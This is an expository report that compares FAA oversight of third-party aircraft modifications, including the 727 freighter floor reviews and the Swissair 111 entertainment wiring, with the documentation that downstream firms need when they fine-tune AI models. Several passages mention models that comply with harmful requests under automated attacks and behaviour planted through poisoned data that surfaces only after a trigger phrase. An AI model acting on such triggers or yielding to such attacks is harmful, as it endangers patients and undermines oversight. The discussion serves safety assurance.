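The second test loaded a single beam until it broke. FedEx measured a stress of 60,000 pounds per square inch (psi) just before the break, well above the 40,600 psi that the FAA had calculated as the beam's strength. The FAA examined the data and found that the beam had already buckled at about 18,000 psi. The rig held the beam's ends so rigidly that after buckling it hung between them like a cable, which could not happen in a real fuselage. The beam buckled so early because the straps meant to steady it had too little support. When the FAA repeated its calculation for a beam with such poor support, it got about 20,000 psi. The test was meant to refute the FAA's method but confirmed it, and two of FedEx's own consultants agreed that the rig did not represent the aircraft.

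For the third test, engineers applied about 20,000 pounds of force to jack up a container inside a real 727. They had stiffened the container with beams and plywood so the jacks could lift it. The stiffening sent more than 80% of the force to the side locks, leaving little load on the floor beams.

These expensive tests by a capable company show how easily a substitute for design data can mislead. A hospital software supplier could make the same mistake with much cheaper tests if it tried its model on tidy, invented notes when ward doctors write hurried, incomplete ones.

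FedEx also borrowed some assumptions that another FAA office had accepted for the DC-10, a different airliner. The FAA answered that a lenient assumption can be acceptable when stricter ones elsewhere in the same analysis make up for it. FedEx had not used the whole DC-10 method, so it could not rely on one part of it.

### The model built from the repair manual

The Cargo Airline Association, a trade group, asked for higher temporary limits of 4,800 pounds per container in most positions and 8,000 over the wing. To support the request, it submitted a finite-element model of the 727 that it had built from Boeing's structural repair manual and some measurements, without the type design data that define the aircraft.

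The FAA rejected the model because it contained many assumptions about the structure that nobody had validated. The model also covered only a 120-inch length of fuselage and left out the door openings, which change how the floor responds to loads. It did not represent the different structure around the wing and wheel wells, where the association wanted the highest limits. It used FedEx's container layout, so even a correct result would have applied only to FedEx's aircraft.

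The decision did not rule out models built by outsiders. Gordon Hamilton, whose company was developing a floor repair, told FlightGlobal that the repairs were simple and that the hard part was building a model that predicted the loads accurately. His company planned to survey every aircraft, run the results through its model and make a repair kit for each one. The surveys mattered because workshops had installed the conversions differently, as the FAA's team had found. A modifier can replace some missing drawings with measurements if it checks that the model built from those measurements matches the aircraft.

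### The limits and the repairs

The final rules, issued in January 1999, gave operators 90 days to apply the first limits, where the FAA had originally proposed 48 hours. Each STC holder's aircraft had its own rule. These were the limits for aircraft converted under the STCs of Aeronautical Engineers, one of the four holders, using full-size containers:

| Situation | Most of the cargo deck | Around the wing and wheel wells |
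|---|---|---|
| First 28 months, without approved side restraints | 8,000 pounds per two adjacent containers | 12,000 pounds per two |
| First 28 months, with approved side restraints | 9,600 pounds per two | 12,000 pounds per two |
| Afterwards, unless the operator strengthened the floor or justified other limits | 3,000 pounds per container, or 2,700 beside the cargo door | 3,000 pounds per container |

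Operators using the higher temporary limits also had to fly more slowly, keep the aircraft above a minimum weight (a heavier aircraft reacts less to gusts) and load the containers in a set way.

The FAA first proposed an interim period of 120 days. It extended this to 28 months because operators could then strengthen the floors during scheduled heavy maintenance, and because FedEx had supplied loads data that partly confirmed the agency's approximations. The FAA acknowledged that the temporary limits were less safe than full compliance, but accepted the known risk for a fixed time. That decision is easier to defend when a regulator can calculate the size of the shortfall.

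The agency estimated that strengthening a floor to carry the original payload would cost $385,000 per aircraft. Flight International reported that the FAA had approved a cheaper compromise from Kitty Hawk, a cargo airline: a $75,000 kit of side restraints that allowed an average of 6,000 pounds per container position. In 1997, the airlines had asked for the same limit temporarily, without any change to the aircraft, but the FAA refused because its calculations still showed a negative margin.

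The FAA tried a more cooperative approach in its next review, which covered converted McDonnell Douglas DC-8s. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; McDonnell Douglas Model DC-8 Series Airplanes* (2000) describes how STC holders, operators and leasing companies formed a joint task force in 1998, including the holders of all six STCs for DC-8 cargo doors. The members shared information, arranged for FAA engineers to see aircraft converted under each design, and coordinated funding for a review of the supporting data. The task force and the FAA found that the unmodified floor in one of the conversions could not safely carry its approved load. They also found weak door structure, and a hinge that a single crack could eventually break along its whole length.

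When the agency proposed corrections for that conversion, nobody commented. One of the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; McDonnell Douglas Model DC-8 Series Airplanes* (2001), for another pair of DC-8 STCs, put the cost of modifying the floor at $4,100 per aircraft and the cost of a new crash barrier to stop cargo from hitting the crew at $90,000. The lack of dispute may be partly due to the small number of aircraft, since the 2001 directive affected about five worldwide. But competing modifiers that lacked the same data had a strong reason to share the cost of replacing it.

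### Whether missing data caused the failures

Trade reporters at the time attributed the episode to the lack of manufacturers' data, and there is evidence for this. The reviews covered only third-party conversions, not those by the manufacturers or their licensees. Boeing had substantially strengthened the floor of its own 727 freighter to carry the same payload. Charles Perry, the president of Aeronautical Engineers, also expected problems with the DC-8, and Warwick traced these to the difficulty of validating assumed loads without the manufacturer's data.

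But the FAA found the fault in the 727 floors with commonly accepted methods that were available when the companies applied for their STCs, and it did not use a finite-element model. The FAA did use Boeing's confidential loads data, which it refused to publish as trade secrets, and this weakens the comparison somewhat. But it reached the same conclusion when it repeated the analysis with the loads data FedEx had submitted, so a modifier could have obtained good enough loads data without Boeing's consent.

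The applications also had gaps that no manufacturer's file would have filled. The FAA found no stress analysis of the floor in FedEx's original data package. A later analysis for half-size containers covered downward loads but not upward loads, which the rules also required. In other packages, the applicants had recorded negative margins and never resolved them. This problem was worse in the 747 case, where the 1988 engineering report listed more than 100 negative margins and recommended a reinforcing strap but included no analysis showing that the strap would be enough. The FAA inspected one aircraft and found some of the straps missing.

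Anyone comparing the two weight limits could have seen that the 727's floor would have to carry 2.6 times as much weight per inch on unchanged beams. The FAA should also have caught this in its review. The agency explained that its designees, private individuals authorised to approve data on its behalf, may approve details that its own staff never see.

The missing data seem to have mattered more for correcting the danger than for detecting it. Simple calculations were enough to show that the floors and fuselages were too weak, but engineers needed detailed loads to decide how much metal to add and where. GATX-Airlog spent more than two years and $5 million obtaining them after the fact. If the original applicant had stopped in 1988 because it lacked loads data, it would have faced much the same engineering problem, but no aircraft would have been grounded.

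### Data from abandoned certificates

Sometimes the manufacturer no longer exists. US law then lets the FAA release engineering data without the owner's consent to someone who wants to keep an aircraft airworthy or improve it. The text in OpenJurist's *49 U.S.C. § 44704* sets three conditions:

- The certificate has been inactive for at least three years, although the FAA may shorten this period to deal with an unsafe condition.
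- The FAA has searched diligently and cannot find the owner or the owner's heir.
- Releasing the data will make aviation safer.

The law covers STCs as well as original type certificates. It defines engineering data as drawings and specifications, including the original design data and suppliers' data for individual parts. The FAA must keep any data it holds on inactive certificates, but it can release only what it has, and it may still refuse to release it.

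None of this would have helped the freighter companies, because Boeing was easy to find and its certificates were active. The same section also requires makers of large airliners to give the FAA safety assessments of certain automatic systems, but does not require them to share the assessments with modifiers.

If an AI developer closes, its test records and safety reasoning may disappear, and no regulator has a file to release. Copies of any open weights will probably survive on other people's computers. Without those records and reasoning, a modifier would have to rely on whatever it could learn from the weights.

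### What an AI modifier can reconstruct by testing

A modifier with the weights can reconstruct quite a lot. The hospital supplier can run the base model as often as it likes, at little cost and without damaging it, and measure how often the model refuses a dangerous request, chooses the right dose or prompts for a child's weight. The supplier doesn't need the developer's results for behaviours like these, just as a firm with access to a 727 can measure a beam for itself. A supplier with only interface access can measure the same behaviours, as long as the developer doesn't change the model in the meantime.

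The supplier will learn much less about how the model came to behave that way. If the base model prompts for a child's weight, tests cannot show whether the developer trained it to do so or the behaviour arose by accident. This matters when the model is updated, because the developer will probably check that a deliberate safeguard still works but may not check an accidental one. Tests also cannot recover the training data. A high score on a medical examination may mean that the model learned the questions in training, so the supplier has to write new ones. Behaviour planted through poisoned data may appear only after a particular phrase, which the supplier would have to guess.

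The worst case is also much harder to find for a prescribing assistant than for an aircraft. The aviation rules specified which gusts and manoeuvres an aircraft must withstand, so engineers could calculate which beam would be under the most stress. No similar list exists for a prescribing assistant, and no theory predicts which patient's note will cause its worst error. Three thousand successful prescriptions can be used to estimate the failure rate on similar cases, but they are little help in predicting how the assistant will handle an unusual combination of drugs, illness and missing information, much as the average weight of FedEx's containers was little guide to the weight of the heaviest.

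AI models also lack a calculated margin of safety. A correct answer does not show how close the model was to giving a wrong one. The supplier can roughly estimate the margin by making its tests harsher than the real use it expects, with more misspellings, longer records, contradictory entries and deliberate attempts to defeat refusals. The medical model described earlier had a thin margin of this kind, since it refused plain harmful requests but complied under some automated attacks. However, nobody knows what the equivalent of a 1.5 safety factor would be, or whether a model that withstands one kind of harsh test is more likely to withstand another.

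Where evidence is missing, the supplier can restrict the product, as the FAA restricted the freighters. It might limit the tool to adult patients and a short list of medicines, and enforce those limits with ordinary software outside the model. A pharmacist could check every draft until the supplier had enough results to relax the rule. These restrictions would make the product less useful, as the payload limits did the 727, and would protect patients only from the dangers the supplier had identified. The FAA could choose a safe weight because its engineers knew that too much weight would break the floor, whereas a supplier that excludes children is relying on its own judgement that the serious errors will be in children's prescriptions.

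## How an original developer can pass on evidence

When the hospital supplier excluded children from its prescribing tool, it was guessing where the model's most serious errors would be. The original developer may already know. For example, it might have trained the base model to prompt for a child's weight and noticed that the model does this less often after fine-tuning on notes that omit weights. EU law requires developers to pass on some documentation, but little of it covers findings like this. The aircraft, medical and truck industries have four other ways of passing evidence from one company to another, which differ mainly in who reads the evidence and who can withhold it.

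### What the supplier needs and what it gets

To plan its tests properly, the supplier would need the following from the developer:

- **A description of the training data.** The supplier could then write questions the model has not already seen, and find out which patients or languages the data neglect.
- **Evaluation methods and raw results.** An average score is of limited use. The supplier needs the questions, settings, judge and individual answers, so that it can rerun the same test on its own version.
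- **Known weaknesses.** These include faults that the developer found and repaired, because fine-tuning may undo a repair.
- **The assumptions behind the safety argument**, such as that a person reads every answer before acting on it.
- **Conditions of safe use**, such as the languages, record lengths and tools that the developer tested.

In Europe, a supplier whose product counts as a medical device also has to manage the product's risks under the Medical Device Regulation. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* argues that the general capabilities of a fine-tuned model conflict with the regulation's approach, in which the provider defines, estimates, reduces and monitors each risk. The supplier can list the ways a draft prescription might go wrong but knows much less about what else the model can do, and the original developer is the obvious party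 to ask.

When a developer releases open weights, the supplier gets the model and whatever the developer chose to publish about it. For example, OpenAI published scores from its worst-case experiment on gpt-oss, but a supplier cannot tell from a score which kinds of question the model got wrong.

A supplier with only a fine-tuning interface usually knows less. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* notes that vendors of proprietary, continuously updated models do not disclose the weights or the make-up of the training data, and sometimes do not even give a precise version number. It advises researchers to record the dates they used the model, keep transcripts, and say so when the vendor does not guarantee a stable version. A hospital supplier could sensibly do the same, but transcripts only show how the model behaved at the time.

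Developers cannot supply everything on the list either. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, says that generative models often learn from datasets so large that developers typically cannot know everything in them. FDA staff acknowledge that even a fully cooperative developer could therefore give only a partial description.

### What EU law gives to downstream firms

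Article 53(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to document it for "downstream providers", firms such as the hospital supplier that build the model into their own AI systems. According to the European Commission, the developer must offer this documentation without waiting for a request, and it should help these firms understand the model's capabilities and limitations. The Commission's *Annex XII* page lists the minimum contents, which are mostly technical: intended tasks, licence, architecture, formats, integration instructions and some information about the data.

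Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice record these details in a standard form. The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* marks each item for the EU's AI Office, for national authorities, for downstream firms, or for some combination of them. Compared with the supplier's needs, it looks like this:

| What the supplier needs | What downstream firms receive | What only authorities can obtain |
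|---|---|---|
| Training data | Types of data, broad categories of source, methods of cleaning and processing | How the developer selected the data; their amount, subjects, regions and languages; checks for bias |
| Evaluation methods and results | A list of any evaluation code the developer has made available | Nothing further |
| Known weaknesses | Nothing, unless a restricted use hints at one | Nothing further |
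| Assumptions behind the safety argument | Nothing | A short account of design choices and assumptions, though not a safety argument |
| Conditions of safe use | Intended or prohibited uses, suitable types of system, acceptable use policy | Nothing further |
| Identity of the exact version | Model name and release date | Evidence of authenticity, such as a digital fingerprint |
| Size and training compute | A range for the number of parameters | More precise size (AI Office only); training compute |

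*The EU AI Act and General Purpose AI Models*, by the law firm DAC Beachcroft, lists limitations among the form's contents, but the closest item on the form concerns uses that the developer restricts or forbids. A developer could complete every field truthfully without mentioning that its model sometimes confuses milligrams with micrograms.

Two of the restrictions seem hard to justify. A digital fingerprint would let the supplier confirm that it had downloaded the right file, without revealing how the developer made the model. The supplier needs the original training compute to apply the EU's one-third threshold, but only authorities can obtain that figure through the form.

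Authorities receive the items meant for them only on request and where strictly necessary for their work. One permitted purpose is to assess a high-risk system that one company has built on another's model. A regulator examining the hospital product could therefore read the developer's reasons for its training decisions, which the supplier had never seen. But the form gives the supplier no right to start this process or to cite the material in its own support.

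The supplier may not receive even the items meant for downstream providers. A developer can be exempt from providing them if its licence allows anyone to use, modify and distribute the model without monetisation, if it publishes the weights, architecture and usage information, and if the model does not pose systemic risk. It must still publish a summary of the training content. Developers of models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to fine developers of newer models since August 2026.

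A supplier could ask for more than the form provides, because Annex XII is only a minimum and the Act's stated purpose is to let downstream firms understand the model's limitations. DAC Beachcroft adds that developers who sign the Code must publish contact details for such requests. The supplier could reasonably argue that it cannot understand a model's limitations without any test results, but it would have to rely on the Act's purpose, because Annex XII does not mention test results.

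### The manufacturer's statement of no objection

European aviation rules let an STC applicant choose between working alone and working with the manufacturer. The text published by EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, sets out the procedure:

1. The applicant declares whether it will prepare all the certification data itself or rely on an arrangement with the owner of the original data.
2. If it works alone, it needs nothing from the manufacturer.
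3. If it relies on an arrangement, the manufacturer examines the information in the application, including the certification programme, and must indicate that it has no technical objection.
4. The manufacturer must also agree to collaborate on the continued airworthiness of the changed aircraft.
5. The applicant shows that the change and the affected area comply. It then receives an STC for the specific configurations it has covered.

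In a statement of no objection, the manufacturer says only that it knows of no technical reason why the applicant's plan should fail. The applicant still has to prove that the change complies. But the statement is useful because an engineer at the manufacturer who knows why two cables run separately might notice that the applicant plans to put them together.

In the hospital case, the supplier would send the developer a description of its clinical notes, its prescribing tool and its test plan. It could describe the notes without sharing patients' records, for example by stating how many involve children and how often they give a weight. Someone on the developer's staff might know that the base model learned to prompt for weight from a small set of examples, and could then object that the plan didn't test this behavior. Of the four arrangements, this is the only one in which somebody who knows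 the base model looks at the actual change.

But this method takes skilled people's time for every modification. A developer whose model has thousands of fine-tuned descendants could not examine each one, and few would be worth examining. The method would suit a prescribing assistant better than a tool for summarising meetings. The developer would also need to see the actual training data or an honest description of it, because the quality of any objection depends on that information.

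### Buying the original data

The European rules refer to an arrangement with the data's owner, but the companies set its price and terms. In a simple data licence, the two sides agree which reports the modifier needs and for what change. The manufacturer supplies the reports on conditions, such as a fee and a ban on sharing them. The modifier uses them in its own analysis and shows that they apply to its design. The regulator judges the result as it would any other application.

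Such data can be worth millions of dollars, as GATX-Airlog found when it had to work without them. A manufacturer that also sells conversions could charge a competitor a price that reflects this value, or refuse to share the data.

European law requires holders of type certificates and STCs to make operational suitability data available to the airlines that need them. These data include material for training pilots and the list of equipment that may be out of order when an aircraft departs. EASA's guidance allows holders to set conditions that protect their intellectual property. Airlines do not usually compete with the aircraft's designer, so this duty is easier to impose than a duty to give loads data to a rival conversion company. Still, it shows that a company can be required to share information under a licence.

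The hospital supplier could buy the developer's full results on dosing questions. It would need permission to show them to the regulator and the hospital, because otherwise it could not use them as evidence. It should also insist that the results include failures, because a developer selling evidence about its own model would prefer to show the successes. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a law firm's summary, recommends that companies using third-party models review their contracts for version control, audit rights and notice of updates. These terms matter most to a supplier with interface access, because it has no copy of the model.

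### Master files that only the regulator reads

A master file lets one company support another's application without showing that company the evidence. The FDA's *Device Master Files* describes how this works for medical devices. A component maker sends its confidential information to the FDA, which gives the file a number. The maker writes a letter authorising a particular client to refer to the file, and the client includes the letter in its application. FDA reviewers then read the file and the application together. If the file is incomplete or inaccurate, the client's application may suffer, even though the client could not have found the problem.

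Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer who spoke to MedTech Dive, compares this to a drug in a gel capsule. The capsule's maker may want to keep its ingredients secret from the drug company, but the FDA needs to know them to assess the drug.

The file does not amount to approval of the component. For drugs, the FDA neither approves nor disapproves a master file and ordinarily reads it only in connection with an application that cites it, according to the regulation as reproduced by FindLaw. The holder must tell every authorised company in writing when it changes the file. For devices, the holder must also warn clients before changing the product, and it cannot withdraw its authorisation once the FDA has relied on the file to approve a client's application.

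In August 2026, an FDA discussion paper raised the possibility of master files for AI models. The agency's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices had not directly addressed the use of other companies' models (DLA Piper, 2025). The discussion paper suggests that developers could voluntarily file information about a model's architecture, data sources, known limitations, failure modes, safeguards and results for different patient groups, along with commitments about updates. Hall Render stresses that such a file would not clear the model for any medical use. The device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective, which means testing the finished device, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

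This list fits the supplier's needs much more closely than the EU's form does, because it includes failures and test results. Covington mentions model cards, the summaries that developers publish with their models, as one possible format. But under its existing programme the FDA expects a master file to contain substantial confidential information, so refiling a public model card would probably not be enough.

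The proposal is at an early stage. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is not guidance and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. Comments closed on 19 October. The health department told MedTech Dive in September that the FDA had not yet authorised any device using generative AI. However, *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares applications for such devices, describes one cleared in December 2025, in which a language model conducts the conversation, backed by a fixed protocol. Either way, the FDA has little experience of the products these files would support.

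Suppose the developer's file records that the base model prompts for a child's weight because of particular training examples. The supplier submits its fine-tuned product with a letter referring to the file. An FDA reviewer can see that the clinical notes rarely give weights, connect this to the file and ask for a test. The supplier could not make that connection because it has not seen the file. The reviewer might miss it too, but a supplier that ran the paper's proposed tests could find the fault without knowing what was in the file, because according to Innolitics those tests cover follow-up questions and weight-based dosing.

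The FDA does not accept this division of knowledge for every product. Its *Biologics License Applications and Master Files* (2024) bars makers of most biological medicines from relying on a master file for the medicine itself or the substance it is made from. These products can be very sensitive to small changes in manufacturing. The FDA concluded that an applicant generally cannot identify and control the risks without knowing the whole process, and that splitting the information between two companies creates a risk that is "very difficult to mitigate". It made exceptions for experimental products and, to avoid shortages, for certain older ones.

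A fine-tuned model resembles a biological medicine more than a drug in a capsule. The base model is the core of the product, and small differences in training can change its behaviour in ways that are hard to predict. But the supplier can test a model far more cheaply than a drug company can test a medicine, and even the original developer does not fully know how its model came to behave as it does. A rule as strict as the one for biologics would exclude almost every modified model. It would be better for the regulator to hold the confidential file and for the supplier to receive a written list of the weaknesses that bear on its product.

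### What stays compliant if left alone

Truck makers often sell a chassis with a cab to another company, which adds the body and finishes the vehicle. In the 1970s a US court held that such vehicles needed "dual certification", with each company certifying its own part, as the road safety agency NHTSA recounted when it revised the rules in 2005. The chassis maker has to supply an incomplete vehicle document. Navistar's *Incomplete Vehicle Document* (2021), for example, states on its cover that it must stay with the truck until somebody has certified the completed vehicle, and that later manufacturers may use its statements as a basis for certification.

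For each safety standard, the chassis maker chooses one of three kinds of statement, which the Code of Federal Regulations' *49 CFR Part 568* (2005) illustrates with examples. The right-hand column below is invented, to show what the developer of a base model might write:

| Statement | Example for a truck | Possible statement for a base model |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1: complies if left alone | The wipers will comply if nobody alters their components | The model refuses 98% of the requests in the attached test if nobody changes its weights or standing instructions |
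| Type 2: complies under stated conditions | The air brakes will comply if the axles are within their weight limits, the centre of gravity is no more than nine feet high, and nobody alters the brakes | The model reads records reliably in English, up to 20 pages, when a person checks the answer |
| Type 3: no statement possible | The chassis maker cannot determine compliance from the parts it supplied | The developer has not tested the model for drafting prescriptions |

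According to eCFR, the document must also summarise all the applicable standards in one chart, and the chassis maker certifies that the document's statements were accurate on the date of manufacture. The body builder checks whether it has kept to each condition. Where it has not, or where the chassis maker made no statement, it does its own work. It must finish the truck so that the whole vehicle complies. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for final-stage manufacturers* (2005) lets the body builder choose the standards in force when the chassis maker built the chassis, when it finished the truck itself, or on any date in between.

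The document would appeal to the hospital supplier because the developer writes it once and anyone who downloads the model can use it without asking permission. The prescribing wrapper leaves the weights unchanged but adds standing instructions, so the supplier would see immediately that the refusal result above no longer covers its product. The Type 3 statement may be the most valuable, because it takes the developer almost no effort to write and would stop the supplier from assuming that a model with good medical scores had passed some test of prescribing.

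The document would help less with the fine-tune. A body builder can leave the wipers alone while it works on the brakes, but fine-tuning can affect every behaviour at once, so it would violate nearly all the Type 1 conditions. Useful Type 2 statements would say how much fine-tuning a behaviour survives, for instance that the model still prompts for weight if at least one in ten training notes records it. Developers would have to run many experiments to support such a statement, and the result might not hold for a different kind of data.

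### The case for compulsory sharing

Most of these arrangements depend on the developer's willingness to take part, which the FDA doubts. A question in its discussion paper, quoted by Innolitics, refers to developers' "limited incentive to disclose". A developer that files reports of its model's failures does extra work, helps possible competitors, and creates a record that its critics might obtain, while much of the benefit goes to modifiers and their customers.

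The main argument for requiring the developer to share its evidence is that it already has the evidence, and another copy costs little. The supplier would have to pay to reproduce some of it and could never reproduce the rest, such as the reasons for a training decision. If the supplier goes without the evidence, patients bear much of the risk. Lawmakers have already accepted part of this reasoning. The Act's explanation, on the European Commission's *Recital 101* page, is that downstream firms need a good understanding of a model both to integrate it and to meet their own legal duties.

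Compulsory sharing might still help less than its supporters hope, because some of the freighter applicants missed weaknesses they could have found without the manufacturer's data, or left them unresolved. Sharing would most help a careful supplier facing a hidden dependency, like the one between prompting for weight and safe dosing. A short compulsory document like the truck maker's, but which also lists known weaknesses, would meet much of that need. The case for making developers review each modification is weaker because of the time it would take.

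A supplier mainly needs to know how the model fails and under what conditions the developer tested it. This reveals much less than a detailed account of the training data and methods. Developers' most obvious objection to sharing such an account is that it could help a rival build a competing model using trade secrets they may have spent heavily to discover. A regulator can hold the detailed account in a master file, but it would need staff who can understand the file and notice what matters for each product.

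A list of weaknesses could also help attackers. If the developer explains exactly which wording defeats its safeguards, somebody will use it. This objection is weaker for models with open weights, because a determined attacker can already test them without limit, while a small hospital supplier may lack the time or skill to do so. The developer could describe the kind of weakness publicly and give the working examples only to the regulator and to modifiers whose identity it has checked. Some information, such as how to get the model's help with a biological weapon, should not go to ordinary modifiers at all, because they do not need it.

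Sharing schemes can also give the developer more power over its rivals. A company that must give its consent can delay, demand a high price or find a technical objection to every competing product. GATX-Airlog, for example, had to turn to a competitor for its structural analysis. Europe addresses this problem for aircraft by keeping a route that needs no consent, and an AI scheme should do the same for modifiers that can produce their own evidence. The scheme could also set a deadline for objections and require reasons that a regulator can check. The FDA's ban on withdrawing authorisation after approval would only partly protect products already in use, because a developer that cannot withdraw its letter can still switch off the model it provides through its interface. The supplier would therefore also need a contractual promise of continued access.

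The hardest objection to answer is that modifiers would rely on evidence that no longer applies. A supplier with excellent results will be tempted to show them to the hospital, even if they all describe the model before fine-tuning. Conditions and dates on each statement would make this harder to do by accident. The document could also separate results that a modifier may cite as proof from results that serve only as a baseline for its own tests. After fine-tuning, nearly all the behavioural results would fall into the second group. They would still save the supplier considerable work by showing which questions to ask again and how the base model answered them.

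## Swissair 111 and changes that do not fit the original's safety procedures

A modifier can have accurate documents about the original product and build a change that works as intended, but still make the product less safe by interfering with a safeguard elsewhere in it. A change is compatible if the original's safeguards, including its emergency procedures, still work after the change.

A change can be incompatible with an aircraft without being defective itself. Testing a seat-back screen on its own can reveal a defect such as overheating. The same test would find nothing wrong with a screen that works properly but is incompatible with the aircraft because it stays on after the pilots think they have switched it off. Engineers therefore have to consider emergency procedures as well as parts when they work out the area a change affects.

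Swissair Flight 111 had an entertainment system that stayed on in this way. The aircraft, a McDonnell Douglas MD-11, crashed into the sea off Nova Scotia on 2 September 1998, killing all 229 people on board. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada (TSB) found no link between the way the system was connected to the aircraft's power and the fire that caused the crash, but it traced in detail how a system with this flaw had obtained an STC.

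### The switch that no longer cut the power

McDonnell Douglas designed the MD-11 so that all "non-essential" cabin equipment drew power from eight cabin buses, which are shared lines that each feed many circuits. One switch in the cockpit turned off all eight. According to the TSB's *Air transportation safety investigation report A98H0003*, this switch was the first item on Swissair's checklist for smoke of unknown origin. If the smoke cleared, the source was probably in the cabin equipment. If it didn't, the pilots went on to cut the aircraft's three generator buses one at a time, which shut down systems more important than the cabin equipment. The whole checklist could take 20 to 30 minutes, so a wrong conclusion at the first step could waste time the crew did not have.

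The entertainment system let passengers watch films, shop and gamble on touch screens. According to the TSB's *In-flight entertainment network (IFEN)*, the system's maker, Interactive Flight Technologies, offered to install it free in return for a share of the gambling revenue. Swissair rejected the offer in 1995, mainly because its engineers were concerned about the system's weight and power needs, but accepted a later offer in 1996. The plan was to equip up to 257 seats on each MD-11.

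The installer, Hollingsead International, first planned to power the system from the cabin buses. Its engineers noted in a draft electrical load analysis from August 1996 that crews switch these buses off by hand in abnormal conditions. They then found that the cabin buses could not supply enough power for 257 seats, so they moved four of the system's six power units to AC Bus 2, which the cabin switch does not turn off.

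One section of a January 1997 draft lists all six units on the cabin buses, while another lists four of them on AC Bus 2. The engineers had removed all mention of the cabin buses from the version that Hollingsead approved later that month. This took out an outdated description of the wiring, but also the only reminder that the buses needed to be switched off.

AC Bus 2 could have been a safe choice with either of two additions, but nobody pursued them. Hollingsead could have added a relay that cut off the entertainment system whenever the pilots used the cabin switch, or a flight manual supplement could have told the pilots how to turn the system off separately.

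The system also had no on/off switch of its own. The airline's specification called for one in the cabin, but Interactive Flight wanted to control the system through software, and its contract penalised the company whenever passengers could not use the system. The pilots could instead pull a circuit breaker in the cockpit. The labels on the new breakers for the power units did not show which bus fed them, although the manufacturer's standard was to include this. By early 1998 the companies had agreed to add a switch, but they had not finished the work when the aircraft crashed.

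By that time the original reason for using AC Bus 2 had weakened. Revenue was disappointing, so Swissair and Interactive Flight had limited the system to first and business class, or 61 seats on the accident aircraft. One of its power units was live but supplied nothing. Hollingsead did not update the approved load analysis for the smaller system. An update might have led someone to ask whether the cabin buses could now supply enough power.

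### How responsibility dispersed

Six organisations had some responsibility for the project, and each had a reason to think that another was dealing with the power connection.

| Organisation | Its part in the project | Where its checking fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive Flight Technologies | Made the system and was responsible to Swissair for the whole project | Lacked the expertise to verify its subcontractors' work |
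| Hollingsead International | Designed the connection to the aircraft and installed the system | Did not consider how moving the power units would affect emergency procedures |
| Santa Barbara Aerospace | Certified the system on the FAA's behalf and owned the STC | Did no design or installation work, and relied largely on Hollingsead's reputation and documents |
| SR Technics, the airline's engineers | Wrote the specification and inspected the installation work | Did not receive Hollingsead's load analysis until it asked for it after the crash |
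| FAA | Oversaw Santa Barbara and accepted its project plan | Relied on Santa Barbara to report changes to the plan |
| Swiss Federal Office for Civil Aviation | Allowed the installation on Swiss aircraft | Accepted the FAA's STC without validating the system itself |

Under the contract between Interactive Flight and Hollingsead, Swissair would define how the system connected to the aircraft's power. Swissair's specification described how the system should perform but did not cover the connection, and the TSB found no record that Interactive Flight or Hollingsead had asked for the missing information. Interactive Flight thought Swissair's approval of the design covered the way the system fitted into the aircraft, while Swissair thought it only confirmed that the maker had followed the specification.

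McDonnell Douglas, the manufacturer, might have noticed the problem if it had reviewed the design. One of its engineers might well have asked why cabin equipment was on AC Bus 2. The TSB's *Supporting technical information A98H0003* records that the company supplied aircraft data when SR Technics requested them, but that nobody asked it for a review. The rules for this project did not require a statement of no objection.

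Santa Barbara described the project to the FAA in a letter of intent in August 1996. The letter referred to a compliance checklist "applicable to the telephone installation", apparently left over from another job, and neither Santa Barbara nor the FAA corrected it. Santa Barbara also said that the pilots' panels would not change. Hollingsead later put five circuit breakers in the cockpit, but Santa Barbara did not send the FAA an amended letter.

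In response to the letter, FAA staff asked for flammability tests and a "bowling ball" test of whether the modified tray tables could injure a passenger's head. Both requests were sensible, but they concerned hazards in the new equipment itself. The FAA did not ask what the cabin switch would turn off once the equipment was installed.

### What the "non-essential" label hid

Santa Barbara's letter called the system "non-essential, non-required", meaning that the aircraft could fly safely without it. This was true, but it did not show that the aircraft was safe with the system installed.

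The label affected how much analysis the project needed. Section 25.1309, the rule on system safety, requires applicants to consider both normal operation and failure, but according to the TSB, the first step of the analysis in practice concentrated on failure. If an entertainment system fails, passengers lose their films, so engineers would class the consequences as minor and consider the analysis complete. On the MD-11, the danger was that the system kept working normally while the pilots believed it was off.

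Santa Barbara therefore relied on a qualitative assessment based on engineering judgement and past experience. The companies tested the installation only for electromagnetic interference and the effects of system failure. In December 1996, Santa Barbara replied to an FAA audit of its earlier projects by writing that typical "non-essential" electronics "do not impact the operation of the aircraft". The TSB found that the FAA agreed with the reply.

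The label also made the FAA's own specialists less vigilant. One FAA group was responsible for judging how modifications affect pilots, and the agency had not delegated that job. Santa Barbara nevertheless concluded in the letter that the system would not significantly increase the crew's workload, and the group accepted that conclusion.

The first review after the crash repeated the same mistake. The investigators asked the FAA which bus powered the entertainment system and, if it was not a cabin bus, why not. On 16 October 1998, four FAA specialists spent about four hours reviewing the STC's compliance data with Santa Barbara's staff. They reported that the system was on a cabin bus and concluded that it met the rules. The FAA corrected this in a report dated 6 November, according to the TSB. By then Swissair had disabled the system on its MD-11s and Boeing 747s.

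A longer FAA review followed, and Santa Barbara surrendered the STC. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; McDonnell Douglas Model MD-11 Series Airplanes* (1999) prohibited further installations under it. No US-registered aircraft had the system, but an operator could still have used the approved data to install it.

The FAA then reviewed about 180 other STCs for entertainment systems. The questions listed in the FAA's *Airworthiness directives* included whether the crew could cut the power without losing systems needed for safe flight, and whether they could do so without pulling circuit breakers. The TSB reported that in about 10% of the designs, the crew could not cut power to the entertainment system without interfering with essential systems. The FAA issued 18 directives requiring changes. This review is better evidence of a general weakness than the Swissair case alone, because it covered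 many modifiers and aircraft types.

### What investigators established about the fire

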